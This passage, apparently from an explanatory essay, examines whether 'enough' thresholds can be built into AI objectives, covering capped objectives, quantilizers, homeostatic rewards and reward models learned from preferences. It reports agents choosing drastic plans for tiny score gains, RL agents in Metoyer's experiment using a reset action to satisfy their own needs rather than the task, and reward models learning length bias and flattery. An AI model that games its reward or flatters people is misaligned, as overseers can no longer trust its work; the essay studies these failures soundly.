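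Where families lose respect unless they pay for a lavish wedding, the wedding is a necessity by Smith's test, just as the linen shirt is. An outsider can believe that a poor family will be humiliated without one and still think that people should change the custom instead of funding it. Many insiders may agree, particularly those who have gone into debt for a wedding. Doyal and Gough's critical autonomy helps here because it requires that people be able to question the customs that set their own minimum.

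She can also accept a threshold without treating every shortfall below it as equally urgent. A British household without a streaming service and a Malian household without clean water may both lack something on their country's list, but the Malian household risks cholera, while the British one risks feeling left out of a conversation. An official who compares the households by dividing each one's shortfall by its national threshold will miss this difference.

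## What an optimiser does with a written threshold

A human official who has secured a decent diet for every household will usually stop there, because she has other things to do and would hesitate to take extreme measures for a tiny improvement. An artificial agent (a program that chooses actions according to an objective) may have no other goals and no such hesitation. Its designers might hope that a threshold in the objective will make it stop.

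### The last one per cent

Suppose a town uses an agent to obtain 100 tonnes of food for the winter. The objective is min(x, 100), where x is the number of tonnes delivered, and failure scores 0. The agent can place a modest order with the usual supplier, or it can buy every warehouse and lorry in the region.

| | Modest plan | Drastic plan |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| Tonnes delivered if it succeeds | 100 | 1,000 |
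| Expected tonnes | 99 | 999 |
| Expected capped score | 99 | 99.9 |

Without the cap, the drastic plan is ahead by 900. The cap reduces its lead to 0.9, but a maximiser picks the higher score however small the lead. The agent gets no credit for the extra 900 tonnes and takes the drastic plan only because it is slightly more likely to work.

More extreme plans might succeed with probability 0.9999 or 0.99999. They would add another 0.09 and then 0.009 to the expected score, so the gains shrink but never reach zero. The score stops rising with extra food once there is enough, but the expected score keeps rising with the probability of success, much as the asymptotic curves in needs theory approach the optimum without reaching it. To make the agent stop, its designers have to specify an acceptable risk of failure as well as a sufficient amount of food.

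The philosopher Nick Bostrom described an early version of this problem in *Superintelligence* (2014). An agent whose goal is to make at least a million paperclips can never be completely sure that it has made them. If it maximises the probability of success, it has a reason to keep checking its count, or to make more paperclips in case it has miscounted.

A satisficer that accepts any expected score of at least 95 may take either plan. This is an improvement because it doesn't have to take the drastic plan, but nothing in its rule discourages it from doing so. In a 2011 blog post, the researcher Stuart Armstrong argued that a satisficer might turn itself into a maximiser, since a maximiser would be good at reaching the required level.

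These arguments assume the drastic plan does no harm that the objective counts. If the town's objective covered the whole region, and the plan left people elsewhere hungry, their shortfalls could easily outweigh a gain of 0.9. So part of the problem is that the objective is too narrow.

But a wider objective doesn't solve the problem if it is capped, because it still doesn't count losses that leave people with just enough, like the retired couple's. With a cap, the agent has no reason to pile up a surplus, but it also has less reason to leave other people's surplus alone.

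### Choosing among the better human plans

In 2016 the researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, an agent that limits how hard it optimises. It works in three steps:

1. Designers specify a base distribution, which gives the probability of each plan under some trusted way of acting, such as the behaviour of experienced food managers.
2. The agent ranks the plans by expected score.
3. It picks at random from the best fraction q of the distribution, keeping the relative probabilities that the plans had there.

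Suppose managers would choose the drastic plan once in 10,000 times, and q is 0.1. Restricting the choice to the best tenth makes each remaining plan at most ten times as likely as before, so the agent takes the drastic plan at most once in 1,000 times. In general, for any cost that is never negative,

expected cost for the quantilizer ≤ (expected cost under the base distribution) / q

If the drastic plan does £5 million of damage and the others do none, the managers' expected damage is £500 and the quantilizer's is at most £5,000. A maximiser that always takes the drastic plan does £5 million of damage. The method's main attraction is that the bound covers harms the designers never thought of, because it limits how much more likely any plan can become.

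The protection weakens as q falls. If q is 0.0001 and the drastic plan ranks first, the quantilizer takes it every time. The risk also accumulates over repeated decisions. If the risk is one in 1,000 per decision, an agent that makes 1,000 independent decisions has a 63% chance of taking the drastic plan at least once, compared with about 10% for the managers.

A quantilizer's stopping point also depends on what people usually do, which may have little to do with what anyone needs. If even the best tenth of the managers' plans would leave some households hungry, the agent's plan will too.

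*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) uses a related rule, under which an agent chooses better actions more often but doesn't always choose the best. It applies this rule to a measure of how many different goals people can reach. The measure has no threshold but gives extra weight to people with little power, so the proposal is closer to prioritarianism than to sufficiency.

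### Aiming for a level

Another approach is to make the threshold a target. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, call such a target an aspiration, meaning a set of acceptable values for the expected totals of one or more quantities. In one of their examples, an agent has to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each.

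With a single quantity, the method works roughly like this:

1. The agent calculates the lowest and highest expected totals that it could reach from each situation.
2. It freely picks a candidate action, using any criterion its designers like.
3. If that action would lead to too high an expected total, the agent also considers one that leads to a lower total, and vice versa.
4. It chooses between them at random, with probabilities that bring the expected total into the acceptable range.
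5. It then adjusts the target for the situation it reaches and repeats the process.

Suppose the town wants an expected total of exactly 100 tonnes. The first action would yield at least 110 tonnes on average, and the second at most 80. The agent takes the first with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3, because 110 × 2/3 + 80 × 1/3 = 100.

The target is met on average, but a town that gets 80 tonnes this winter still doesn't have enough food. Dima and colleagues suggest preferring actions that keep the variance low. They also show how to set targets for the probabilities of events, such as a 98% chance that the town has enough food, which fits a theory of needs better than a target for the average.

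A minimum probability doesn't rule out the drastic plan, however, because 0.999 is also above 0.98. The designers could add a maximum of 0.995, but if the usual supplier then became more reliable at no extra cost, the agent might have to let some deliveries fail to stay within the range. Like the official who had good food dumped in a lake, the agent would be wasteful, but its rule would require the waste.

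A better solution is to put the upper limit on something else. The designers could require at least a 98% chance of enough food and allow the agent to use at most 5% of the region's lorries. This excludes the drastic plan without penalising success. But the designers have to think of limiting lorry use in advance, whereas the quantilizer's bound also covers harms they did not foresee.

Dima and colleagues also discuss more general precautions, such as preferring actions that stay close to a default way of behaving, or avoiding situations from which the agent could make the world very unpredictable. They use measures of these properties to make some actions more likely than others, but advise against maximising or minimising any of the measures, since that might bring back the problems they want to avoid.

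Their guarantee assumes that the agent has an accurate model of a finite world in which no situation recurs. They prove that the method meets any achievable target under these conditions, and their experiments measure how quickly it finds suitable policies, which are rules for choosing actions in each situation. No one has yet tested whether the precautions would make an agent safer in a more realistic world.

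### Penalising excess

A maximiser has no reason to avoid a surplus on the flat part of a capped objective. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore suggest an objective that falls again after the agent has received a satisfactory amount:

u = −|T − x|

With T = 100, delivering 100 tonnes scores 0, and both 70 and 130 tonnes score −30. The paper proposes this score for an agent that shares resources with others and should not gather more than it needs, but reports no experiment with it.

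In the food example, the drastic plan now scores about −899 on average, because it delivers 900 tonnes too many. The modest plan scores −1, so the agent chooses it. But if the agent can also buy every warehouse, deliver exactly 100 tonnes and leave the rest where it is, that plan scores −0.1 and beats the modest one. The penalty removes the agent's reason to deliver too much, but the agent still has a reason to make success more certain.

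Penalising excess also makes little sense when x is people's welfare. If the households were about to reach 130 on a scale where 100 is enough, the agent could improve its score by making them worse off. Under a capped objective, its score would be the same at 130 as at 100. The penalty makes more sense when x is something the agent takes from others, such as money or fuel, and the households' welfare has a separate score that never falls as their welfare rises.

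The designers also have to decide whether to apply the objective to each outcome or to the average outcome. Suppose a gamble delivers either nothing or 200 tonnes, with equal probability. Its average is 100 tonnes, so it gets a perfect score if the formula uses the average. If the formula scores each outcome first, both outcomes score −100. Vamplew and colleagues recommend scoring each outcome first when every outcome matters, as it does for a household that has to eat this winter.

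Scoring the average would reduce the pressure for certainty. The agent could order 101.01 tonnes from the usual supplier and expect 0.99 × 101.01 = 100 tonnes, which would earn a perfect score. But this would also allow the dangerous gamble. Scoring each outcome rules out the gamble but gives the agent a reason to remove the last 1% of risk. So the designers can't eliminate the pressure for certainty just by changing where they apply the formula.

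One practical advantage of the proposal is that an agent could learn suitable behaviour for several values of T at once. The people affected could then compare the results before choosing a value, which might help a citizens' group more than a formula would.

### Rewards for relieving a need

Animals often stop when they have had enough, because too much food or heat harms them, just as too little does. The neuroscientists Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin (2014) used this idea in a theory of learning. In their model, a drive measures how far the body is from its ideal state, and the reward for an action is how much it reduces the drive.

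Suppose the ideal level of some nutrient is 100, an animal is at 60, and its drive is the distance between them.

| Meal | New level | New drive | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 30 | 90 | 10 | 30 |
| Adds 20 | 110 | 10 | 0 |
| Adds 20 | 130 | 30 | −20 |

The rewards add up to 10, which is the initial drive of 40 minus the final drive of 30. The total can never exceed 40, however many meals the animal eats. If it gets hungry again, the increase in its drive counts as a negative reward, so it can't raise its total by starving itself and then eating.

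Researchers call this kind of goal homeostatic, after the processes that keep the body's condition stable. *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* draws on a 2017 blog post that recommended such goals to make AI less dangerous. In the food example, though, a homeostatic reward still favours the drastic plan, because that plan is more likely to meet the need.

*From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) presents a set of small simulated worlds for testing agents with these goals. An agent moves around a grid looking for food and drink, with separate penalties for having too little and too much of each. Extra food doesn't make up for a lack of drink, as Doyal and Gough would also insist. Some of the worlds contain gold and silver, which have no upper limit, to test whether the agent neglects its needs to collect them.

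Pihlakas discusses a rule under which an agent meets its safety goals up to a threshold before it pursues anything else. This is the threshold-first ranking that some sufficientarians use. He suggests that many safety goals should instead allow small departures and give rapidly increasing weight to larger ones, which resembles squaring each shortfall.

He also argues that bounded goals lower the stakes and so reduce the incentive for extreme actions. The calculation for the town supports this, since the cap cut the drastic plan's advantage from 900 to 0.9. But a perfect maximiser will act on even a tiny advantage, so lower stakes help only if something else counts against the extreme action.

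### Language models with two needs to balance

An agent may also fail to stop when stopping would give it the best score. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested two language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on simple text versions of these problems. Each model had ten runs of 100 steps on each problem, with access to the full history of its actions and rewards.

In the easiest homeostatic problem, the model had to keep one level close to a target. At each step it could add to the level or do nothing, and the level also drifted at random. The model earned a point for each unit it added. If the level was more than 10 units from the target, the model lost 10 points for every unit of distance. Both models mostly succeeded and could wait when the level was too high.

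With two independent levels, both models sometimes pushed one of them far beyond its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini managed both levels well for about 40 steps, then kept adding to the second until that level was more than 200 units too high. At the last step, the model earned 9 points for what it added and lost 2,270 for the excess. In another run, it raised the amount it added by five on most steps and finished almost 11,000 units above the target.

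The models did badly with diminishing returns as well. In this test they divided ten units a step between two goals, each with a logarithmic reward, and lost points if the totals became unbalanced. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave everything to the first goal from the 11th step on. Its last ten units added about 0.9 to that goal's reward but would have added 6.3 to the other's. A hint about the need for balance helped but did not prevent every failure. So replacing the threshold with a curve, as a prioritarian might suggest, would not have solved the problem.

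Pihlakas and Kuriakose say these failures resemble those of a runaway optimiser. But the models were losing points, so they were not simply maximising the rewards they saw. One explanation the researchers offer is that a language model tends to repeat patterns in its own earlier answers. This fits the run in which the amounts kept rising by five, though the experiment doesn't show what caused it.

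The researchers describe examples but give no failure rates, so it is unclear how common the problem was. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. Still, the results are a good reason to test an agent with several needs over a long period, since a short test with one need would have missed most of these failures.

### An agent that can reset its own needs

An agent might also satisfy the measure of a need without meeting the need. For example, an agent running a food programme could mark every household as fed if it had access to the records. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested whether capping the total reward makes such tampering harmless.

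In the main task, an agent in a small grid had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. It learned by trial and error from numerical rewards (reinforcement learning). It received almost 1 point for reaching the goal quickly. It also had three artificial needs: to see new views, pick things up and open doors.

Each of the three needs started at 0.5 and grew over time. The agent's drive was the sum of the squares of its needs, so it started at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. As in Keramati and Gutkin's theory, the agent received a reward whenever its drive fell. The total reward from needs in one attempt could therefore never exceed 0.75.

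Metoyer then gave some agents an extra action that reset all their needs to zero. Agents with this action learned to solve the task in 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, the figures were 0 of 20 with the action and 20 of 20 without it.

The agents would have earned more points by solving the task, so a preference for easy satisfaction over hard work doesn't explain their behaviour. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of the main task and found that an agent could use the reset once or twice, reach the goal and earn at least 1.46 points, after discounting later rewards. The trained agents earned about 0.7, whereas an ideal maximiser would have tampered a little and still finished the task.

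The agents kept choosing almost at random rather than pressing the reset all the time. In two of the four settings, they used the reset less often than a purely random agent would. They usually found the key but rarely opened the door. Metoyer says they failed to learn the task.

He suggests that even a random agent uses the reset so often that its needs stay low. It then collects most of the 0.75 without learning anything useful, and the frequent small rewards for relief drown out the rare reward for reaching the goal. This is plausible, but he did not test it.

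A comparison within one setting of the main task shows how much the reset mattered.

| Rewards and options | Runs that solved the task, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Reward for the goal only | 11 |
| Goal and needs, no reset | 20 |
| Goal and needs, free reset | 1 |
| Goal and needs, reset costs 0.01 | 3 |
| Goal and needs, reset costs 0.1 | 20 |
| Goal and needs, reset costs 1 | 20 |

The need rewards helped the agent when it had to act in the world to earn them. When it could satisfy its needs directly, it did worse than with no need rewards. A penalty of 0.1 for each such reset restored the success rate, although the agent learned more slowly than it did without a reset.

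Some agents got stuck even without the reset. When needs grew quickly, they often kept dropping the key and picking it up again. This kept one need low while the other two stayed near their maximum, and it lost them points overall. The behaviour closely resembles that of the language models that attended to one goal and neglected another, though it did not persist in Metoyer's second task.

These results come from two small simulated tasks and one learning method, in a single-author preprint. Metoyer recorded his predictions before each of the main rounds of experiments and reports that 9 of his 23 hypotheses failed, including his expectation that a cost of 0.1 would be too low. This makes the results more credible, but other researchers still need to repeat them with other learners and in less artificial conditions.

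### How large a penalty is enough?

A cap makes it easier to deter drastic actions with a penalty. If a modest plan reaches the threshold with probability p and otherwise scores 0, its expected score is p × T. No plan can score more than T, so the most that any alternative can add is

(1 − p) × T

In the food example, this is 0.01 × 100 = 1. A penalty slightly above 1 therefore deters every drastic plan it applies to, even one certain to succeed. Without the cap, no fixed penalty is sure to be enough, because some plan might be expected to produce 10,000 tonnes or more.

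The same reasoning helps explain why a small penalty was enough in Metoyer's experiment. In a simplified version of the main task, with the slower growth in needs, he calculated that the best policy gained only 0.012 points from access to the reset, so a penalty of 0.1 per use made tampering a clear loss.

But the designers have to attach the penalty to something they can detect, such as the number of lorries the agent uses or each change it makes to the records. If the agent finds a drastic plan that uses few lorries and leaves the records alone, the penalty won't apply.

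The modest plan also has to be reliable. If it succeeds only 60% of the time, a drastic plan can add up to 40 points, so a penalty that deters every drastic plan must be above 40. The agent would then refuse to requisition lorries even when this was the only dependable way to feed the town. A smaller penalty would let it act in an emergency, but the designers would have to decide how much disruption to accept for a given reduction in the risk of hunger, which the threshold doesn't specify.

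They also cannot rely on the formula alone while the agent is still learning, because the formula describes an ideal maximiser. In Metoyer's simplified task, the ideal agent reached the goal at every penalty he tried, including zero, but the real learners failed in 17 of 20 runs when each reset carried a penalty of 0.01.

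## Can a learned objective contain "enough"?

Designers who write a threshold into an objective have to say what it is. The meal-delivery company in the first section didn't specify a threshold, because it fitted a scoring function to its customers' choices. Engineers build reward models for many AI systems the same way, from people's choices between two outputs, such as two chatbot answers to the same request. Any threshold in the learned objective then has to come from those choices or from how the engineers process them.

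### Scores without a zero

Engineers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each option a score, r, and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = s(r(A) − r(B))

where s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Options with equal scores each win half the time. A gap of 2 gives the better option a probability of 0.88, and a gap of 3 gives it 0.95. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most likely.

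Suppose three meals score 1, 3 and 6. We would then expect people to choose the second over the first 88% of the time and the third over the second 95% of the time. Scores of 11, 13 and 16 lead to the same predictions, because only the gaps between scores matter. The choices rank the meals, but they don't show whether all three are feasts or all three leave people malnourished. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 textbook on deep learning, therefore advises against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of utility.

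The starting point of the scores can also differ from one request to the next. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues explain in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) that engineers can add any fixed amount to the scores of all the answers to one request without changing the fit. A score of 5 may therefore mean a terrible answer about tax but an excellent poem.

The gaps reflect how reliably people choose one option over another, so they don't measure how much people benefit either. If 99% of people would rather have a free mint with their lunch than not, the model scores lunch with the mint 4.6 points higher. If 95% prefer an adequate diet to an inadequate one, it scores the adequate diet only 2.9 points higher, even though the diet benefits them far more.

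### When people are indifferent

A score learned from comparisons can still level off, even though comparisons have no zero point. Suppose people choose between diets that rate 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 for nutrition. They prefer 40 to 30 and 50 to 40, but pick at random among the top three. The fitted score will rise up to a nutrition rating of 50 and then go flat, and engineers could take the point where it flattens as the threshold.

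This works only if the data record people's indifference, and people are often indifferent. Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena compare answers from two unnamed chatbots. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, a 2026 analysis of the site, found a median tie rate of 11.4% across pairs of chatbots and 21.1% among closely matched pairs.

The Bradley–Terry model does not allow for ties, a limitation noted in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Engineers can leave ties out of the data, but the learned reward can then keep rising where most people see no difference. Suppose 100 people compare two adequate meals, and 80 call them equal, 15 prefer the larger and 5 prefer the smaller. Without the ties, the larger meal wins 75% of the time, which gives a reward gap of 1.1. If each tie counts as half a win for both meals, the larger one wins 55% of the time and the gap is 0.2. *Reward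 Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) analyses this kind of bias and proposes a correction, though its experiments used no ties recorded by real people.

Another solution is to add ties to the model. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes a 1967 version in which a judge declares a tie when two options seem to differ by less than some amount, η. This threshold applies to the difference between the options, so two bad meals can tie as easily as two good ones.

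A tie can also hide strengths that cancel out. *EditReward* (2025), which is about judging edited images, takes pairs that tie overall because each image is better in a different respect, and turns each pair into two training examples with opposite winners. Similarly, people might rate a diet that lacks protein equal to one that lacks vitamins, even though neither is adequate.

### Tie-breakers

If people must choose between two adequate options, they may pick the longer answer, the bigger portion or the more flattering reply, and these small preferences add up. Suppose 95% of people prefer an adequate meal to an inadequate one, which gives a score gap of 2.94. Above that level they hardly care about size, but 60% pick the next size up when they have to choose, so each increase adds 0.41. Eight increases add 3.24, which is more than the gap between inadequate and adequate. A council that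 maximised the total score would then give one household a meal eight sizes above adequate before it gave another household an adequate one.

Researchers have found tie-breakers of this kind in real systems. Prasann Singhal and colleagues reported in *A Long Way to Go* (2023) that longer answers accounted for much of the gain in reward when they trained language models on learned scores. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, say that people judging work outside their expertise use length, fluency and confidence as signs of quality. They add that people reward agreement more consistently than correction, so a system trained for approval learns to flatter. *RightDiff* (2026) describes RM-Bench, a benchmark that uses deliberate errors and more polished styling to test whether a reward model scores substance above style.

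Slight preferences are often unstable as well. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of chatbot answers again after three days. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons, where chance would give about 50%. "Slightly better" judgments were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on answers that people had called "much better". This makes the test cleaner but leaves out the slight preferences, which would show where improvements stop mattering to people.

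*RewardBench 2* (2025) tests for something closer to a plateau. Some of its questions have several correct answers, such as a request to name a French city. A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one and the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the correct ones. This is roughly what a believer in thresholds would want. But someone had to decide beforehand which answers were correct, and that is harder to do for adequate homes than for French cities.

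### Pushing a learned score too far

A reward model also scores options that nobody has compared. Suppose all the meals in the data contain between 500 and 1,000 kilocalories, and people usually prefer the larger one. A straight line and a curve that levels off at 1,100 may fit these choices equally well, but the line gives a meal of 5,000 kilocalories a far higher score. Engineers who choose the line remove the threshold without meaning to.

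Optimising a learned score makes its errors worse. In best-of-N sampling, a system writes N answers and delivers the one with the highest score. Suppose it writes 32 equally good answers and the reward model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The system will deliver the answer with the largest positive error, so that answer's score will be about 2.1 too high on average.

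Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgment and trained smaller ones to imitate it. When they optimised a smaller model's score, the stand-in's score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-N sampling, the stand-in's score followed a curve of the form

d × (α − β × d)

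where d measures how far the optimisation has moved the system from its original behaviour, and α and β are positive constants that depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β).

So engineers should stop optimising at the point where the reward model becomes too unreliable to follow. That point doesn't depend on whether people have enough. With a better reward model, it would come later even if people's needs were the same.

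### Reading a goal from behaviour

Engineers can also infer an objective from people's behaviour, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. They usually assume that a person is maximising something, perhaps with occasional mistakes, and look for the goal that best explains her actions. This assumption can badly misrepresent someone who stops at "good enough".

Suppose a woman passes three cafés on her way to work, with lunches that rate 40, 55 and 80. She satisfices, buying from the first café that rates at least 50. On 19 days out of 20 she stops at the second café, and on the other day it is closed, so she goes on to the third. An observer who ignores the closure and assumes that she maximises will conclude that she prefers the lunch rated 55 to the one rated 80, by a gap of 2.9 in log-odds. A delivery service built on this inference would keep sending her the worse lunch, even if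 the better one took no extra time or money.

More varied data could reveal her threshold to an observer who allowed for satisficing. If roadworks made her walk the other way, she would reach the best café first and stop there. The observer could then see that she walks past anything below 50 and takes the first lunch above it.

But the threshold may not mean that 50 is enough for her. A maximiser who dislikes searching would use a similar rule, as Simon's house seller could. To tell the difference, we can offer her the lunches rated 55 and 80 together. If she takes the better one, 50 was the rating at which she stops looking, and better food still does her some good.

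Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). An observer cannot separate what a person wants from how she chooses by looking at her behaviour alone, because different goals combined with different ways of choosing can produce the same actions. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. Engineers have to assume something about how people choose, and more observations of the same kind won't correct a wrong assumption.

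### Letting people reject every option

A direct way to learn what is acceptable is to ask. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, let the person judging choose answer A, answer B or neither. They fix the score of "neither" at zero, so that

R(A) = ln(P(A chosen) / P(neither chosen))

An answer scores above zero if people are more likely to choose it than to reject everything. This supplies the missing zero point, which can vary with the request, since people may tolerate small errors in a story that they would not accept in a factual answer. An earlier dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, also let people mark both answers as invalid, but engineers used that label only to remove those pairs.

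The new zero point depends on keeping the true proportion of rejections in the data. Suppose people reject both answers 20% of the time, and an engineer balances the data so that rejections make up half of it. Every answer's score then falls by 1.39, according to Rho and Lee's formula for the resulting bias. An answer that should score 1 now scores −0.39 and counts as unacceptable, even though people's judgments of it haven't changed.

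A score just above zero also leaves many people dissatisfied. At 0.4, about 40% of judgments would favour rejecting the answer. That may be tolerable for a film recommendation, but not for a diet.

Rho and Lee trained a small language model to write positive film reviews, using a sentiment classifier, a program that rates how positive a text is, instead of human judges. They chose the threshold that their reward model learned by treating a review as acceptable if the classifier gave it more than a 50% probability of being positive. They then added random noise to simulate human choices.

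They then tested best-of-N sampling on 1,000 requests. The system accepted 104 unacceptable reviews with one sample and 210 with 32 samples, although the average quality of its reviews rose. On hard requests, more samples mostly gave the system more chances to find a bad review with a score that was too high.

A mark that is safe for a person who looks at a few options can be too low for a machine that looks at many. Rho and Lee's remedy is to raise the mark as the system takes more samples, from 0.26 with 4 samples to 0.75 with 32. The system writes 16 reviews, stops if the best one passes, and otherwise writes 16 more. This reduced wrong acceptances to 63, while average quality fell only slightly, from 0.486 to 0.466.

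Even with real judges, accepting something does not show that it meets a need. A hungry woman offered a poor meal or nothing will take the meal. Adaptive preferences make this worse, because someone who expects little will rarely press "neither". A better test would ask the woman to compare each meal with one that a nutritionist considers adequate, but then the nutritionist has set the threshold.

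### Flattening a learned score

Wang and colleagues keep the ordinary comparisons and change the score afterwards. They pick a reference answer for each request, with score r₀, and train the system on

u = ln s(r − r₀)

instead of r. This is the logarithm of the probability that people would prefer the new answer to the reference. Below the reference it rises almost in a straight line, and above it the gains soon become tiny.

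| Score relative to the reference | Transformed score | Gain from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | −4.02 | |
| −2 | −2.13 | 1.89 |
| 0 | −0.69 | 1.43 |
| 2 | −0.13 | 0.57 |
| 4 | −0.02 | 0.11 |

To see why this might help, suppose one answer beats a good reference 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time, a difference a person would hardly notice. In a standard training set-up, the original score increases the second answer's probability relative to the first by a factor of about ten, while the transformed score increases it by only about 1%.

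The curve never goes completely flat, so it resembles the asymptotic curves in needs theory more than a capped objective. But an answer can gain at most 0.69 above the reference. Engineers usually penalise the system for moving far from its original behaviour, and this penalty is more effective when the possible gain is small.

Wang and colleagues trained language models to be helpful and harmless with both kinds of score. The models trained on the transformed score did better at every level of optimisation they compared. They also relied less on shortcuts that raise the original score, such as formatting answers as lists or telling people to consult a professional. Other AI models judged most of these results, so we don't know how much human readers would have noticed the difference.

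They also tried bending the curve at zero instead of at a reference answer's score, which performed worse than no transformation. The original score has no meaningful zero, so a bend there is too high for some requests and too low for others.

Someone still has to choose the reference. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used refusals such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they sampled 64 answers to each request from the untrained system to estimate the 85th percentile. This has the same weakness as a poverty line set at a share of median income. If the system gives bad medical advice, an answer only a little better than its usual advice will count as good enough. The researchers chose the 85th percentile because it worked well, not because it marks the point where people have what they need.

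The transformation has another advantage for anyone who thinks that meeting one need cannot make up for neglecting another. Suppose one answer beats the helpfulness and harmlessness references 90% of the time each, and another beats them 45% and 99% of the time respectively. Both answers have the same total original score, but the balanced answer has a higher total after the transformation, because being extremely good in one respect adds little. A planner could treat food and housing in the same way, though some substitution would still be possible below the references.

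### A threshold when the system answers

Engineers can also leave the reward models unchanged and apply thresholds while the system is writing. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) uses the word "satisficing" for a method that maximises one score, such as helpfulness, while keeping others, such as harmlessness, above set levels. This is constrained maximisation rather than satisficing in Simon's sense, since the method still searches for the most helpful answer.

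The researchers first checked whether the gains from higher harmlessness scores levelled off in practice. They sorted answers scoring from −36 to 0 into six bands and used another model, GPT-4, to judge whether each answer was harmless. The share judged harmless rose with the score and was about 90% for answers above −12. They concluded that raising the score above some threshold was unnecessary.

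On one safety dataset, their method beat a rival by 22.3% on helpfulness, again with GPT-4 as the judge. The rival, which maximised a weighted sum of both scores, did better on harmlessness. When the researchers raised the threshold, harmlessness improved slightly and then levelled off while helpfulness fell, so there was a tradeoff below the plateau.

I would be cautious about treating −12 as "enough". At that threshold, GPT-4 still considered about one answer in ten harmful. That rate may be acceptable for mild rudeness but not for instructions on making a poison. The constraint also applies to the expected score, so scores of −4 and −20 can average −12 even though one is well below the threshold. And the 90% figure comes from answers the system wrote before optimisation. If the method selects answers that only just pass, or that pass because of an error in the score, the share of harmful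 ones could be higher. The researchers leave open whether their method reduces over-optimisation.

The researchers say choosing the threshold is not especially hard, because engineers can use GPT-4's verdicts or human feedback. For their main tests, they aimed for answers that won or tied against the original system's answers half the time on the constrained quality. This rule is clear, but the researchers set it without asking the people who would use the system whether half was good enough.

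### Preferences, interests and needs

Even a perfect model of people's choices would be the wrong objective if welfare is not a matter of getting what one chooses. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguishes several goals an AI system might have: to do what a person says, what she intends, what her behaviour suggests she prefers, what she would prefer if informed, or what is in her interests. These goals can require different actions, for example when a smoker asks for cigarettes. People disagree about what is good for a person, so instead of choosing interests, Gabriel looks for principles that people with different moral beliefs could all endorse.

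*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) goes further. It argues that preferences leave out much of what people value, that people often do not maximise anything, and that rational agents need not. It proposes that AI systems follow standards that suit their social roles and that the people affected could agree on. An AI tutor, for example, would be judged by standards for good teaching rather than by its pupils' ratings. Such standards can easily include thresholds, since we expect a tutor to cover the syllabus but not to teach each child as much as possible.

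In *Needs-aware artificial intelligence* (2023), Ryan Watkins and Soheil Human argue that designers should distinguish needs from wants and explicitly consider needs when building AI. In *Why human–AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025), Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues draw on a psychological theory in which everyone needs autonomy, competence and close relationships. They worry that an AI companion could win a lonely user's approval while making it harder for him to form friendships. His ratings would be high and rising, so a reward model fitted to them would miss his unmet need for close relationships.

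These proposals give designers good reasons to look beyond ratings. But identifying people's needs does not establish how much of each is enough, and autonomy is among the needs with the weakest evidence of a plateau. Designers who work from a list of needs must therefore choose the level that counts as enough, as Doyal and Gough had to.

### A fixed floor, or more than a floor

Two papers from 2026 disagree about how much a floor can achieve. Kazeev and Phan defend a "non-negotiable floor" that requires AI systems to be as competent as possible while staying accurate, honest and lawful. Above this floor, systems can adapt to local customs and values. They think even an agreement among everyone affected, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose, could go wrong if the parties accept corruption. In their example of a country where people commonly get jobs through personal connections, an AI that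 learned local preferences would help keep the practice going.

Their floor is a standard for AI behaviour rather than people's welfare, so an honest and competent assistant could meet it in a town where half the children are hungry. But their reply to the charge that the floor is merely Western is also relevant to welfare thresholds. They admit that their view comes from a tradition, but argue that accuracy can be checked against reality and competence against outcomes, whereas a value such as tolerance of bribery can only be aggregated from what people think.

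Some items on a list of needs pass this test more easily than others. Doctors can check whether a child's diet is stunting her growth, but people have to decide among themselves whether a family needs a week at the seaside. A fixed floor is therefore easiest to defend where it is low. Gasper reached the same conclusion about arguments from harm.

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, object that safety standards give AI a "floor without ceiling", where the ceiling is a picture of excellence, not a limit on provision. They compare current safety work to a psychology that studies only mental illness. They say that avoiding harm leaves AI in a large "satisficing" region where it is neither dangerous nor reliably good for people. They also warn that ratings reward flattery over truth and quick answers over understanding.

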